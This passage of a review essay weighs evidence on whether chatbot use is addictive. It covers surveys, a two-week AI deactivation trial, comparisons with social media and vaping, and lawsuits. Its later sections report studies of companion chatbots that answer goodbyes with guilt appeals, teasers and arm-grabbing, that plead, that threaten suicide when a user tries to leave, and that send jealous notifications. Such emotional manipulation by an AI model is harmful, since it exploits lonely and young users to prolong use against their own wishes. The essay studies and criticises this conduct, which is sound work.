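*Is GPT Use Associated with Addiction?* (2025) reports deepening use under the heading of tolerance, though its participants' answers don't suggest that GPT's effect on them had weakened. The researchers surveyed 22 graduate students from their own academic network, all of whom used GPT extensively for research. Twelve said their use had deepened over time, and one of them explained that it increased when there was a lot of information to get through. Some students also tried newer models, which the paper compares to always wanting the latest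 smartphone, but at least one wanted better models to work faster and more precisely.

No student in the survey reported conflict or relapse. Seven had never tried to cut down, and one asked, "why would I?" The paper concludes that GPT's role as a tool makes these traits different from those of substance addiction.

Babiker, Ali and colleagues avoided the problem when they designed the Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12). Six of its questions measure instrumental dependency, or reliance on the chatbot for tasks and decisions, and six measure relational dependency, or how far a person experiences the chatbot as a social partner. Neither set measures whether a person needs increasing amounts of use. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) criticises earlier scales for treating chatbots mainly as a source of compulsion and paying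 less attention to their roles as tools and near-companions.

Researchers still disagree about what a high score on LLM-D12 means. The Spanish study describes instrumental dependency as the extent to which people build chatbots into their thinking and decisions. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) describes it as excessive reliance. A translator who works with a chatbot all day would have a problem under the Turkish description but not under the Spanish one. The scale may help separate people who rely on a chatbot for work from those who rely on it for company, but a high score on either half is not evidence of addiction.

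### Withdrawal and grief

Studies of withdrawal have a similar problem with definitions. Shen and colleagues counted as withdrawal any negative emotion people felt when they couldn't use a chatbot. In the survey of graduate students, 14 of the 22 reported such feelings, but most of them felt bad only when they had a task that needed GPT, like the translator with a contract due.

The Reddit entries include at least one case that fits the stricter definition of withdrawal. The writer repeatedly deleted a chatbot app and downloaded it again each time. Doing anything else made the writer's chest hurt, and only chatting brought relief. Chest pain is also a common symptom of anxiety, so the chatbot may have been soothing anxiety the writer already had. Even so, "grief" doesn't describe this cycle very well.

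Grief is a response to losing someone or something in particular, so if most of the distress on Reddit were grief, it should be concentrated among people who had a companion. Shen and colleagues sorted their entries by type, which allows a rough check. Of the entries that reported symptoms, withdrawal appeared in 13 of the 58 about companions (22 per cent) and 14 of the 83 about escapist role play (17 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common among companion users. So people who mainly wanted stories also felt bad without them, although some were very fond of their characters.

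Evidence for grief comes mostly from cases where companies changed their products. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology. The researchers also studied Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023. Users still had the app, their account and a chatbot with the same name, but those who felt that the update had replaced their companion with a different one were more likely to mourn and valued the new version less.

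Something similar happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o off the standard menu. According to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, many users praised the new model, but others found it "mechanical" and "rigid", and some described profound grief. One Reddit user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the old model back.

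Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was close to a natural experiment on substitutes, because everyone who lost GPT-4o immediately got another capable chatbot in the same app. People who only needed a chatbot should have settled for GPT-5, so the grief suggests that they missed GPT-4o in particular. But a supporter of the addiction view could reply that GPT-5 was a poor substitute because it was colder, much as a weak cigarette may not satisfy a heavy smoker. To rule that out, researchers would need to see how people react to an unfamiliar model as warm as GPT-4o. Posts by the most vocal Reddit users are also weak evidence of how many people grieved, or for how long.

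Posts by younger users contain examples of both reactions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user thought a character could be rebuilt on another service but would not feel like the same companion, which is how a grieving person might talk about a replacement. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a substitute platform with an AI coding tool. This looks more like craving, because the user wanted something to use right away and seemed willing to accept a replacement.

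How people understand the loss of a companion may matter as much as the loss itself. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, summarises an MIT Media Lab paper about people who lost a companion to an update, a shutdown or their own decision to leave. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it, so they could believe it still existed and the company had trapped or altered it. People who thought the loss was reversible could get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. Drug withdrawal fades whether or not the person expects the supplier to return, so a reaction that depends on believing the companion can return is closer to grief or hope.

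### Two weeks without AI assistants

Companies choose when to change a product and users choose when to quit, so neither kind of event gives a fair comparison. A deactivation study makes the comparison fair by randomly assigning some users to stop using a service for a time. Researchers had already run such studies on social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one on AI assistants, the two-week experiment that Dolan described.

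The researchers recruited 625 American adults who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The control group's day off was meant to make the two groups' expectations more alike and to limit uneven dropout.

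The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Number of social interactions a day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

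The gap in daily interactions and time spent socialising widened over the fortnight. People didn't appear to work longer hours as a result, and there was no clear effect on their emotional state or wider well-being.

The drop in loneliness is small. When two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations, a random person from the less lonely group will be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have reported more socialising because they expected it. Dropout was uneven despite the control group's day off, with 86 per cent of the two-week group and 74 per cent of the control group completing the final survey.

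Even so, the result is the best evidence so far that AI assistants displace human contact, and it comes from people who mostly weren't looking for company. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. In the final survey, 7.7 per cent of the two-week group's comments mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as recipes from relatives and ideas from colleagues. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversations. About 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

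This kind of harm can occur without an exaggerated signal or a loss of control. A dishwasher also ends the conversation two people used to have while washing up. This displacement fits the ordinary-use account, provided "ordinary" isn't taken to mean harmless. It doesn't fit the idea that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for people who use them mainly as tools. People who rely on a companion app for company might react differently to losing it, but we can't tell how from the trial.

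The trial provides limited evidence about addiction because it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who couldn't face two weeks without a chatbot would have turned the offer down, and those are the people the addiction view is about. Among participants in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81 per cent kept to the ban throughout, but they had software to help them and were offered an $80 bonus for succeeding.

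Their slips don't suggest that craving wore people down. In the control group, 91.6 per cent got through their single day without a slip. If every day carried the same risk, only about 29 per cent would have lasted a fortnight (0.916¹⁴), but 81 per cent did. Money may explain part of the difference, because the control group had only $5.71 at stake.

People's mood didn't worsen on average when they stopped, as it should have if withdrawal were common. But two or three bad days at the start could fail to show up in a two-week average. The control group also stopped for a day, so comparing the groups would tend to miss any distress that lasted only a day.

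Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the control group did. ChatGPT's records, which 326 participants agreed to share, showed no clear difference between the groups. They also didn't show the rebound one might expect if people had spent the fortnight craving AI. Scores for problematic use fell in both groups, again with no clear difference. The gap in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered this last survey.

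People's daily AI use before the trial did not predict how much their loneliness changed. If each hour with a chatbot did a fixed amount of damage, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. Loneliness changed more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, which sounds more like habit than a drug dose. But early adopters may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI.

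A trial designed to test for addiction would recruit people who had tried to cut down and failed. Researchers would ask them about their mood and urges several times a day in the first week, when withdrawal should be worst. They would also give some participants a different but equally warm chatbot, to help distinguish withdrawal from grief over losing the original one.

### Attempts to quit

Until someone runs that trial, the best evidence about people who struggle to stop is what they tell each other. Some of the Reddit forums that Shen and colleagues drew on are devoted to addiction in general, and people use them as informal support groups, swapping advice and admitting to relapses. One user dreamed of using a chatbot and woke up believing they had broken their streak of days without one. Shen and colleagues cite research that found anonymous peer support helped people with drug problems,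 but they didn't test whether it helps chatbot users. The posts show that some people want to stop and find it hard, but not how many, because people who delete an app and never think of it again have no reason to write about it.

In 79 of the entries, people said whether a particular way of quitting had worked. The most common was to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app or account. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 did not. Replacing the chatbot with something else went much better for people who were hooked on role play. In 18 of 19 entries, they said that a hobby or similar activity had helped, such as writing the stories themselves, drawing, gaming or joining other fans of the same characters. One person advised taking up whatever the characters did, such as trying new recipes if the characters were chefs.

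If writing a story by hand can satisfy the urge, constant validation was probably not what kept these people using chatbots, since writing alone provides none. The coping account, in which they wanted an escape and found another one in a hobby, is a simpler explanation than addiction. Supporters of the addiction view could compare the hobbies to nicotine patches, which also replace part of what the person misses, but patches are meant to be temporary, and someone can enjoy a hobby for years.

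Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who mentioned it and none of the three role players. If the type of use made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 35 times. However, the researchers noticed the pattern after looking through many combinations, so it needs a proper test. The coping account predicts this pattern. One companion user had moved away, gone years without much kindness from anyone, and felt loved by a chatbot. This person deleted the app for good, reconnected with old friends and made new ones.

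## Comparisons with social media and vaping

Researchers have studied heavy social media use for much longer than heavy chatbot use, and pharmacologists know in detail how nicotine causes addiction. Either area of research could help explain compulsive chatbot use, but only if chatbots keep people coming back in a similar way.

### Who compares chatbots with social media

Most people who make this comparison want governments to act sooner than they did on social media. Prinstein (2025), the chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, told the US Senate, "We cannot repeat the mistakes made with social media." In their introduction to After Babel's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch point out that many of the companies behind social media now build chatbots for children.

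The law professor Gaia Bernstein wants companies to prove that companion apps are safe before they sell them, as drug makers must. In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), she uses research on social media to argue that software can damage children's health, though she acknowledges that scientists still debate that research. Stahl and colleagues compare possible AI addiction with problematic gaming and social media use in order to ask who would be responsible for it.

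The psychologist Jean Twenge made a claim closer to the supernormal stimulus view. New Kerala's *US Lawmakers Warn AI Chatbots Pose Grave New Risks to Children's Safety* reports that she told senators companion apps are more worrying than social media because companies design them to be endlessly agreeable.

A company's record with social media is a good reason to distrust its promises about chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots are addictive. Whether they are depends on how they work.

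### Approval, stopping points and money

On Instagram, approval comes from other people. A friend can ignore a photo, and a teenager may feel worse when a classmate's photo gets more likes. A chatbot's approval is private and almost guaranteed. Users avoid the public comparison, but they probably value the approval less, since people value the same words more when they believe a person wrote them.

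Other people also make social media hard to leave. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 on average to have everyone give it up, themselves included. Many apparently used TikTok because other students did. This pressure hardly applies to chatbots, since someone who deletes Replika doesn't miss invitations from friends.

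Social media is also less predictable than a chatbot that nearly always agrees. A person opening an app doesn't know whether anyone has liked their photo or whether the next video will be good, so the slot-machine comparison suits a feed better. But companies can add unpredictable rewards to a chatbot. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns about features borrowed from games, such as random tokens and rewards that a child can unlock only by chatting for long enough.

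A social media feed has no end, and the next video often starts by itself, whereas a chatbot waits for the user to write something. Many conversations end once the user has an answer, but chatbots often finish a reply by offering to do something else. "Instead of infinite scroll, we get a follow-up action after each prompt," Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told 404 Media in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. The offer makes it easier to continue, although the user still has to accept it.

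The business models of chatbots and social media differ most when a chatbot charges a subscription. Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. A chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply. Suppose an hour of conversation costs it 10 cents and a subscriber pays $20 a month. Someone who chats for three hours a day costs the company about $9 a month, and it would make more money if they chatted less and kept paying. If the company also earned 15 cents an hour from advertising, each extra hour would add 5 cents to its profit.

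These figures are invented. A subscription company still wants people to use its chatbot enough to renew, but Bernstein writes that companion companies are increasingly turning to advertising, which would make their incentives much more like those of social media companies.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

The best measurement of compulsive social media use comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for two signs of addiction. One is habit formation, where using something today makes a person want to use it more later. The other is a self-control problem, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

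In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent about two and a half hours a day on these combined.

To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had received no offer, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. About a third of the reduction initially outlasted the payments, as expected if people use the apps partly out of habit.

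The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who understood their own habits would have started cutting down right away to make the paid weeks easier. Participants hardly changed their behaviour before the payments started, which suggests that people don't take habit formation into account.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet the feature cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who used their phones exactly as much as they wanted to would have had no reason to set limits.

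Allcott and colleagues then put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, about twice the effect of the limits. Many people could override their limits after a delay, and those who underestimated their self-control problems probably set their limits too high.

In a later brief for Brookings (2026), the economists explain that habit formation also makes the problem larger. Suppose temptation adds 30 minutes a day to a person's use in every three-week period, and a third of any extra use carries over into the next period. The extra use builds up to 30 + 10 + 3.3 + …, or 30/(1 − ⅓) = 45 minutes a day.

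The 31 per cent is a share of the time people spend, not the share of users who are addicted. It also includes web browsing, which is not always social media use. The economists' definition of addiction would probably cover someone who regularly eats more crisps than they meant to. It is much looser than the criteria for gaming disorder because it doesn't require harm.

### Which measurements exist for chatbots

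In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists recruited 2,743 Facebook users shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about 22 per cent less than the control group.

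The two-week trial without AI assistants is the closest equivalent for chatbots.

| Measurement | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Use after a temporary reduction | Stays lower for weeks | People reported using AI less, but ChatGPT's records showed no clear difference |
| Use when people can set their own limits | Falls by about 16% | No comparable experiment |
| Share of use caused by self-control problems | 31% | No comparable estimate |
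| Effect of stopping | Slightly better well-being | Slightly less loneliness among users of general-purpose assistants |

The missing experiments would not be hard to run. Researchers could offer users of a companion app a way to limit their own time, then measure how many accept, how far their use falls and how often they override the limit. If people who get the most validating replies set the strictest limits, that would be good evidence that validation leads them to use the app more than they intend. Companies could do this fastest because, as Bernd Stahl notes in a commentary in Stuff, they already hold the data needed to find out which features encourage addiction.

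### The court cases

American courts have started to treat the design of social media as a possible cause of harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. A New Mexico verdict had gone against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the jury's verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

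A much larger case, a federal trial in Oakland, California, ended early when Meta settled with 47 states in August. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay about its average monthly revenue in 2025. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure.

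Under the proposed settlement, Meta will cap the time that children can spend on Facebook and Instagram each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. A chatbot company could easily adopt the first two measures, but the third has no real equivalent because other people don't see a chatbot's approval of a user.

None of these cases directly concerns chatbots, and jury verdicts and settlements do not bind other courts. An appeal ruling in the K.G.M. case could set a precedent in California. Bernstein argues that the case can already serve as a model for claims against chatbot companies, because the jury based its verdict on defective design and not on speech. US law protects most speech, and a statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

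Chatbot companies may find it harder than social media companies to rely on Section 230, since their own models write the replies. But a chatbot's design is also harder to separate from its speech. A lawyer can challenge endless scrolling without objecting to any particular video, but challenging flattery means objecting to what the chatbot says. Bernstein calls flattery a functional feature, but a court might disagree.

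The main ruling so far on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech came in a lawsuit that a mother brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case will end without a final ruling on the question.

Even a clear legal victory would be weak evidence that chatbots are addictive. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had harmed one young woman, not how many users lose control of their use or which feature causes it.

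### What makes vaping addictive

No serious source appears to have compared chatbots with vaping in any detail. The nearest comparisons are with drugs in general. The Psychiatric Times commentary likens free chatbots to a drug pusher "giving out free samples at the schoolyard", but accepts that drugs kill many more people. Bernstein's comparison is about who should have to prove that a product is safe, so it would make sense even if chatbots were nothing like drugs.

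Vaping is nonetheless a useful test case because it combines a drug with a very convenient device. An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a mist, which the user inhales. The nicotine reaches the brain within about 10 to 20 seconds. There it attaches to receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's own chemical messengers, which causes other cells to release dopamine. Few people become addicted to nicotine patches, partly because they deliver the drug gradually over many hours.

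Nicotine is partly like a dummy egg in that it fits a receptor that evolved for acetylcholine and stays there longer than acetylcholine would. But a gull has to see an egg to respond to it, whereas nicotine acts on the receptors whatever the user perceives or believes.

With regular use, many of the receptors temporarily stop responding and the brain makes more of them. Withdrawal begins when the person stops and these receptors no longer receive nicotine. American psychiatrists diagnose it when, within a day of stopping or cutting down, a regular tobacco user develops at least four of seven symptoms, which include irritability, poor concentration, increased appetite and insomnia. The symptoms usually peak in the first week and fade over the next few. Brain scans of people who have quit smoking show the number of receptors returning to normal within about three months.

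Nicotine salts made e-cigarettes stronger. Nicotine comes in two main forms, and the one called free-base nicotine irritates the throat. The share of nicotine in this form depends on the acidity of the liquid:

free-base share = 1 / (1 + 10^(8 − pH))

At an alkaline pH of 9, about 91 per cent of nicotine is free-base. Adding an acid turns free-base nicotine into a salt, leaving only about 1 per cent free-base at a pH of 6. People can then inhale much more nicotine without coughing. Juul, the brand that made nicotine salts popular, sold liquid in the United States with about 59 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, almost three times the European Union's limit of 20.

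Flavours also hide the harshness and attract young people. In a 2024 survey of American school pupils, almost nine in ten of those who vaped used flavoured products. Because the mist has little smell and disappears quickly, people can vape in places where they could not smoke.

### Which parts carry over to chatbots

Chatbots are almost as convenient as vapes. A teenager can use either in bed at two in the morning without anyone noticing. A cigarette burns out after a few minutes, which gives the smoker a natural point to stop, but people can use a vape or a chatbot for hours.

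Chatbots appeal to even more young people. *Synthetic companions, real risks* (Gill, 2025) reports that about three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion and around half use one regularly. In the 2024 survey, about 6 per cent of pupils had vaped in the past month. But trying a chatbot is much weaker evidence of dependence than vaping regularly, because many teenagers will have used one only for fun or out of curiosity.

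Validation works somewhat like the flavour or nicotine salt in a vape. It removes the friction that would otherwise limit how much of another person's company someone can stand, just as the acid in a nicotine salt removes the cough. But in a vape, the flavour attracts people and the nicotine keeps them using it. A chatbot contains nothing like nicotine, so if validation attracts people, then validation or some other part of the experience must also keep them coming back.

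Chatbots also have no equivalent of a nicotine dose. Researchers can measure nicotine in a person's blood and change the amount in the liquid without telling the user. In 2018 the psychologist Lynne Dawkins and colleagues had 20 experienced vapers use liquids with 6 and 18 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. People puffed more and used more liquid when it was weaker, which suggests they were trying to keep up their nicotine dose.

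Researchers could run a similar experiment with chatbots by secretly making a companion less validating and recording how long people talk to it. If validation works like a drug, regular users should at first talk for longer to make up the difference, whereas if they simply enjoy it, they should talk for less time. However, users might also talk for longer because they noticed the change and wanted to know what was wrong.

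Nobody has shown that chatbots change receptors the way nicotine does. Claims Journal's article on AI addiction mentions neural patterns linked to heavy use, but these alone don't show a nicotine-like effect, since learning the piano also changes the brain. Chatbots also have no defined withdrawal syndrome, with known symptoms that a measured dose of the same substance relieves.

These differences don't rule out a behavioural addiction to chatbots, since some people lose control of their gambling even though it involves no drug. But the pharmacology of nicotine can't replace the missing evidence on chatbots.

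### Substitutes for smoking and for company

People also defend vaping, as they sometimes defend chatbots, by saying it replaces something worse. Most of the harm from cigarettes comes from burning tobacco, and e-cigarettes burn nothing. In a 2019 trial, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to use e-cigarettes or products such as patches and gum. A year later, 18.0 per cent of the e-cigarette group had quit smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of the other group. But 80 per cent of the quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, so many of them had replaced a deadly dependence with a much less harmful one.

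In the comparison with vaping, the equivalent of smoking is having no one to talk to. Bernstein cites an estimate that a lack of social connection is as harmful as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. She uses the estimate to argue against companion apps, but their defenders could also use it if the apps relieve loneliness.

Data & Society's *Social Snacks* describes a man called Trevor who wanted a girlfriend, couldn't find one and created a "diet" girlfriend, as he called her, in ChatGPT. His metaphor shows a difference from vaping, which gives smokers the same drug as cigarettes. A chatbot may give a lonely person some comfort, but it can't provide other things a partner could, such as hospital visits or introductions to friends.

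Whether the substitution does good overall depends on who makes it. Suppose a share s of users would otherwise have no one, and each gains b from the chatbot. The others would have talked to people, and each loses c. The total effect is positive if

s × b > (1 − s) × c

If the gain and the loss are equally large, the total gain exceeds the total loss only if more than half of users had no one to talk to. If the gain is three times as large as the loss, more than a quarter is enough. Nobody has good estimates of the gain or the loss, and the short experiments on chatbots and loneliness gave mixed results.

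A similar worry about vaping is that people who never smoked will take it up. Likewise, some people who talk to chatbots for other reasons come to treat them as company. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, then asked again about a year later. Among the 331 still using the app, the number whose descriptions involved companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship later, even after the researchers accounted for how they had first used it. The study can't show whether these people would otherwise have spent the time with friends.

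*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, reports examples of helpful substitution. Some users talked to their companion between therapy sessions, and some said it gradually reduced their need for therapy. But the study also identifies two ways companions could replace people. A partner who never needs anything can make the compromises of a human relationship feel less worthwhile, and someone who already has a human partner may give the chatbot attention that would have gone to that person.

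*People are ditching their vapes only to pick up another surprising habit* (Quill, 2026) reports that some adults who try to stop vaping go back to cigarettes. In the two-week trial without AI assistants, by contrast, some people turned to relatives and colleagues. For them, the chatbot had been a substitute for something better. People with no relatives or colleagues to ask might have been worse off during the trial, and the defence of chatbots as a substitute applies mainly to them.

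## Design features that strengthen or weaken compulsive use

Companies can change a chatbot's features whether or not compulsive use turns out to be an addiction. Researchers have tested a few of these features in experiments, which can show whether a feature changes what people do. The evidence on others comes only from user reports or from audits, which show how common a feature is. Some claims are still conjecture.

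### Goodbyes on six companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people try to leave a chatbot conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye or simply close the app. They found a farewell in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so a company that responds to farewells reaches its most involved users.

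The researchers then audited six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
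| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish gave manipulative replies to an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes. In about a third of these replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21 per cent were guilt appeals, in which the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. Guilt appeals therefore followed about 8 per cent of goodbyes. In other replies, the companion pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back by force.

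The audit can't show why these replies appear. Character.AI hosts millions of user-created characters, and a possessive character may object to a goodbye because its creator wrote it that way. The results also don't closely match how the apps make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates among the five and Chai had the lowest. Flourish, a public benefit corporation with no paid extras at the time, shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

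### Experiments on guilt appeals and teasers

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to say goodbye, and Jessie sent one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

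| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Guilt appeal ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Teaser ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the teaser. It is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after an ordinary goodbye. The teaser added 82 seconds and the guilt appeal added 26.

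Participants said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so the experiment doesn't show that a reply can override someone's own wish to leave. Much of the extra chatting also consisted of longer goodbyes. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters of them and responded politely in 43 per cent. Some were kind to Jessie even after the arm-grabbing reply, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

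Participants' ratings suggest that they did not stay for pleasure. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the teaser, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra chatting. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people expected to enjoy continuing no more than they did after an ordinary goodbye. The teaser thus made people want more, at least for a minute or two, without making them expect more pleasure. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

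In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after a guilt appeal, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 43 after the teaser. If real customers behave this way, companies would have a commercial reason to drop guilt appeals, which keep people for only a few more seconds and drive users away, but not teasers, which keep people longer without obviously driving them away.

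In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the abstract of a talk on this research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who recognise a reply as manipulative. Teaching users to spot teasers might therefore help a little.

### Caregiving capture

De Freitas has also proposed a reason guilt appeals might hold people in longer relationships. People seek comfort from an attachment figure, but they also feel moved to comfort someone who seems upset. When a companion acts hurt at a goodbye, the user who leaves loses a source of comfort and abandons a companion that appears to need them. De Freitas calls this the capture of the caregiving system.

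De Freitas's account suggests that chatbots may also displace people by receiving care that users would otherwise have given to friends. This is different from the usual worry that a companion satisfies the need for company, so its user stops seeking friends. De Freitas thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable, as may older people who have lost relatives or pets and have fewer others to look after.

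Caregiving capture would be a kind of supernormal stimulus that exaggerates signals of distress rather than approval. The closest animal example is the begging of the cuckoo chick.

The experiment with Jessie offers the theory little support, since guilt appeals added the least time of the five tactics and guilt did not explain why people stayed. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and few people feel responsible for a stranger's happiness. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work better on users who are already attached. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for the comfort the companion gives them.

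Both predictions still need testing. Researchers could test the first without introducing any new manipulation, by turning off pleading messages in half of the companion chatbots that already send them. If De Freitas is right, conversations should shorten most among the most attached users.

### Companions that resist a break-up

Users' reports give a better idea of what pleading is like in a long relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

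One woman's AI companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and responded with disbelief when she swore she did. Another woman's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay. A third woman planned to delete her app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

In the most extreme case, a woman was dating a chatbot character that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. When she tried to end the relationship, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She left anyway, and the experience made her scared to try another AI relationship. Her reaction fits the finding that people say they would abandon an app that uses coercion.

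Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so these companions did not keep every user. Without a comparison group whose companions accepted a break-up, the interviews can't show whether pleading makes relationships last longer.

Some companions also sent messages first. While one participant was visiting her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. She disliked the jealousy, and her account doesn't show that the messages increased her use. Shen and Yoon list notifications among dark addiction patterns, but their review didn't test whether notifications increase use.

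In a 2019 experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues reported that people who received their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more in control of their phones. People who received no notifications gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. People may find it easier to go without a companion chatbot's messages, because no friend is waiting for an answer.

Account-deletion warnings use a similar appeal. Character.AI has told people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. Such a warning may change some people's minds, but that is conjecture. A company could easily test this by showing half of these people a plain confirmation button instead and comparing how many in each group delete their accounts.

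### Follow-up questions and endless chats

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, has published the broadest list of such features. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, went through hundreds of existing classifications of dark patterns, which are designs that deceive or manipulate users. They kept 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups:

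- collecting and keeping personal data
- misleading users about facts or about what the chatbot is
- prolonging use at the expense of users' autonomy
- creating a false emotional connection
- pressing users to spend money.

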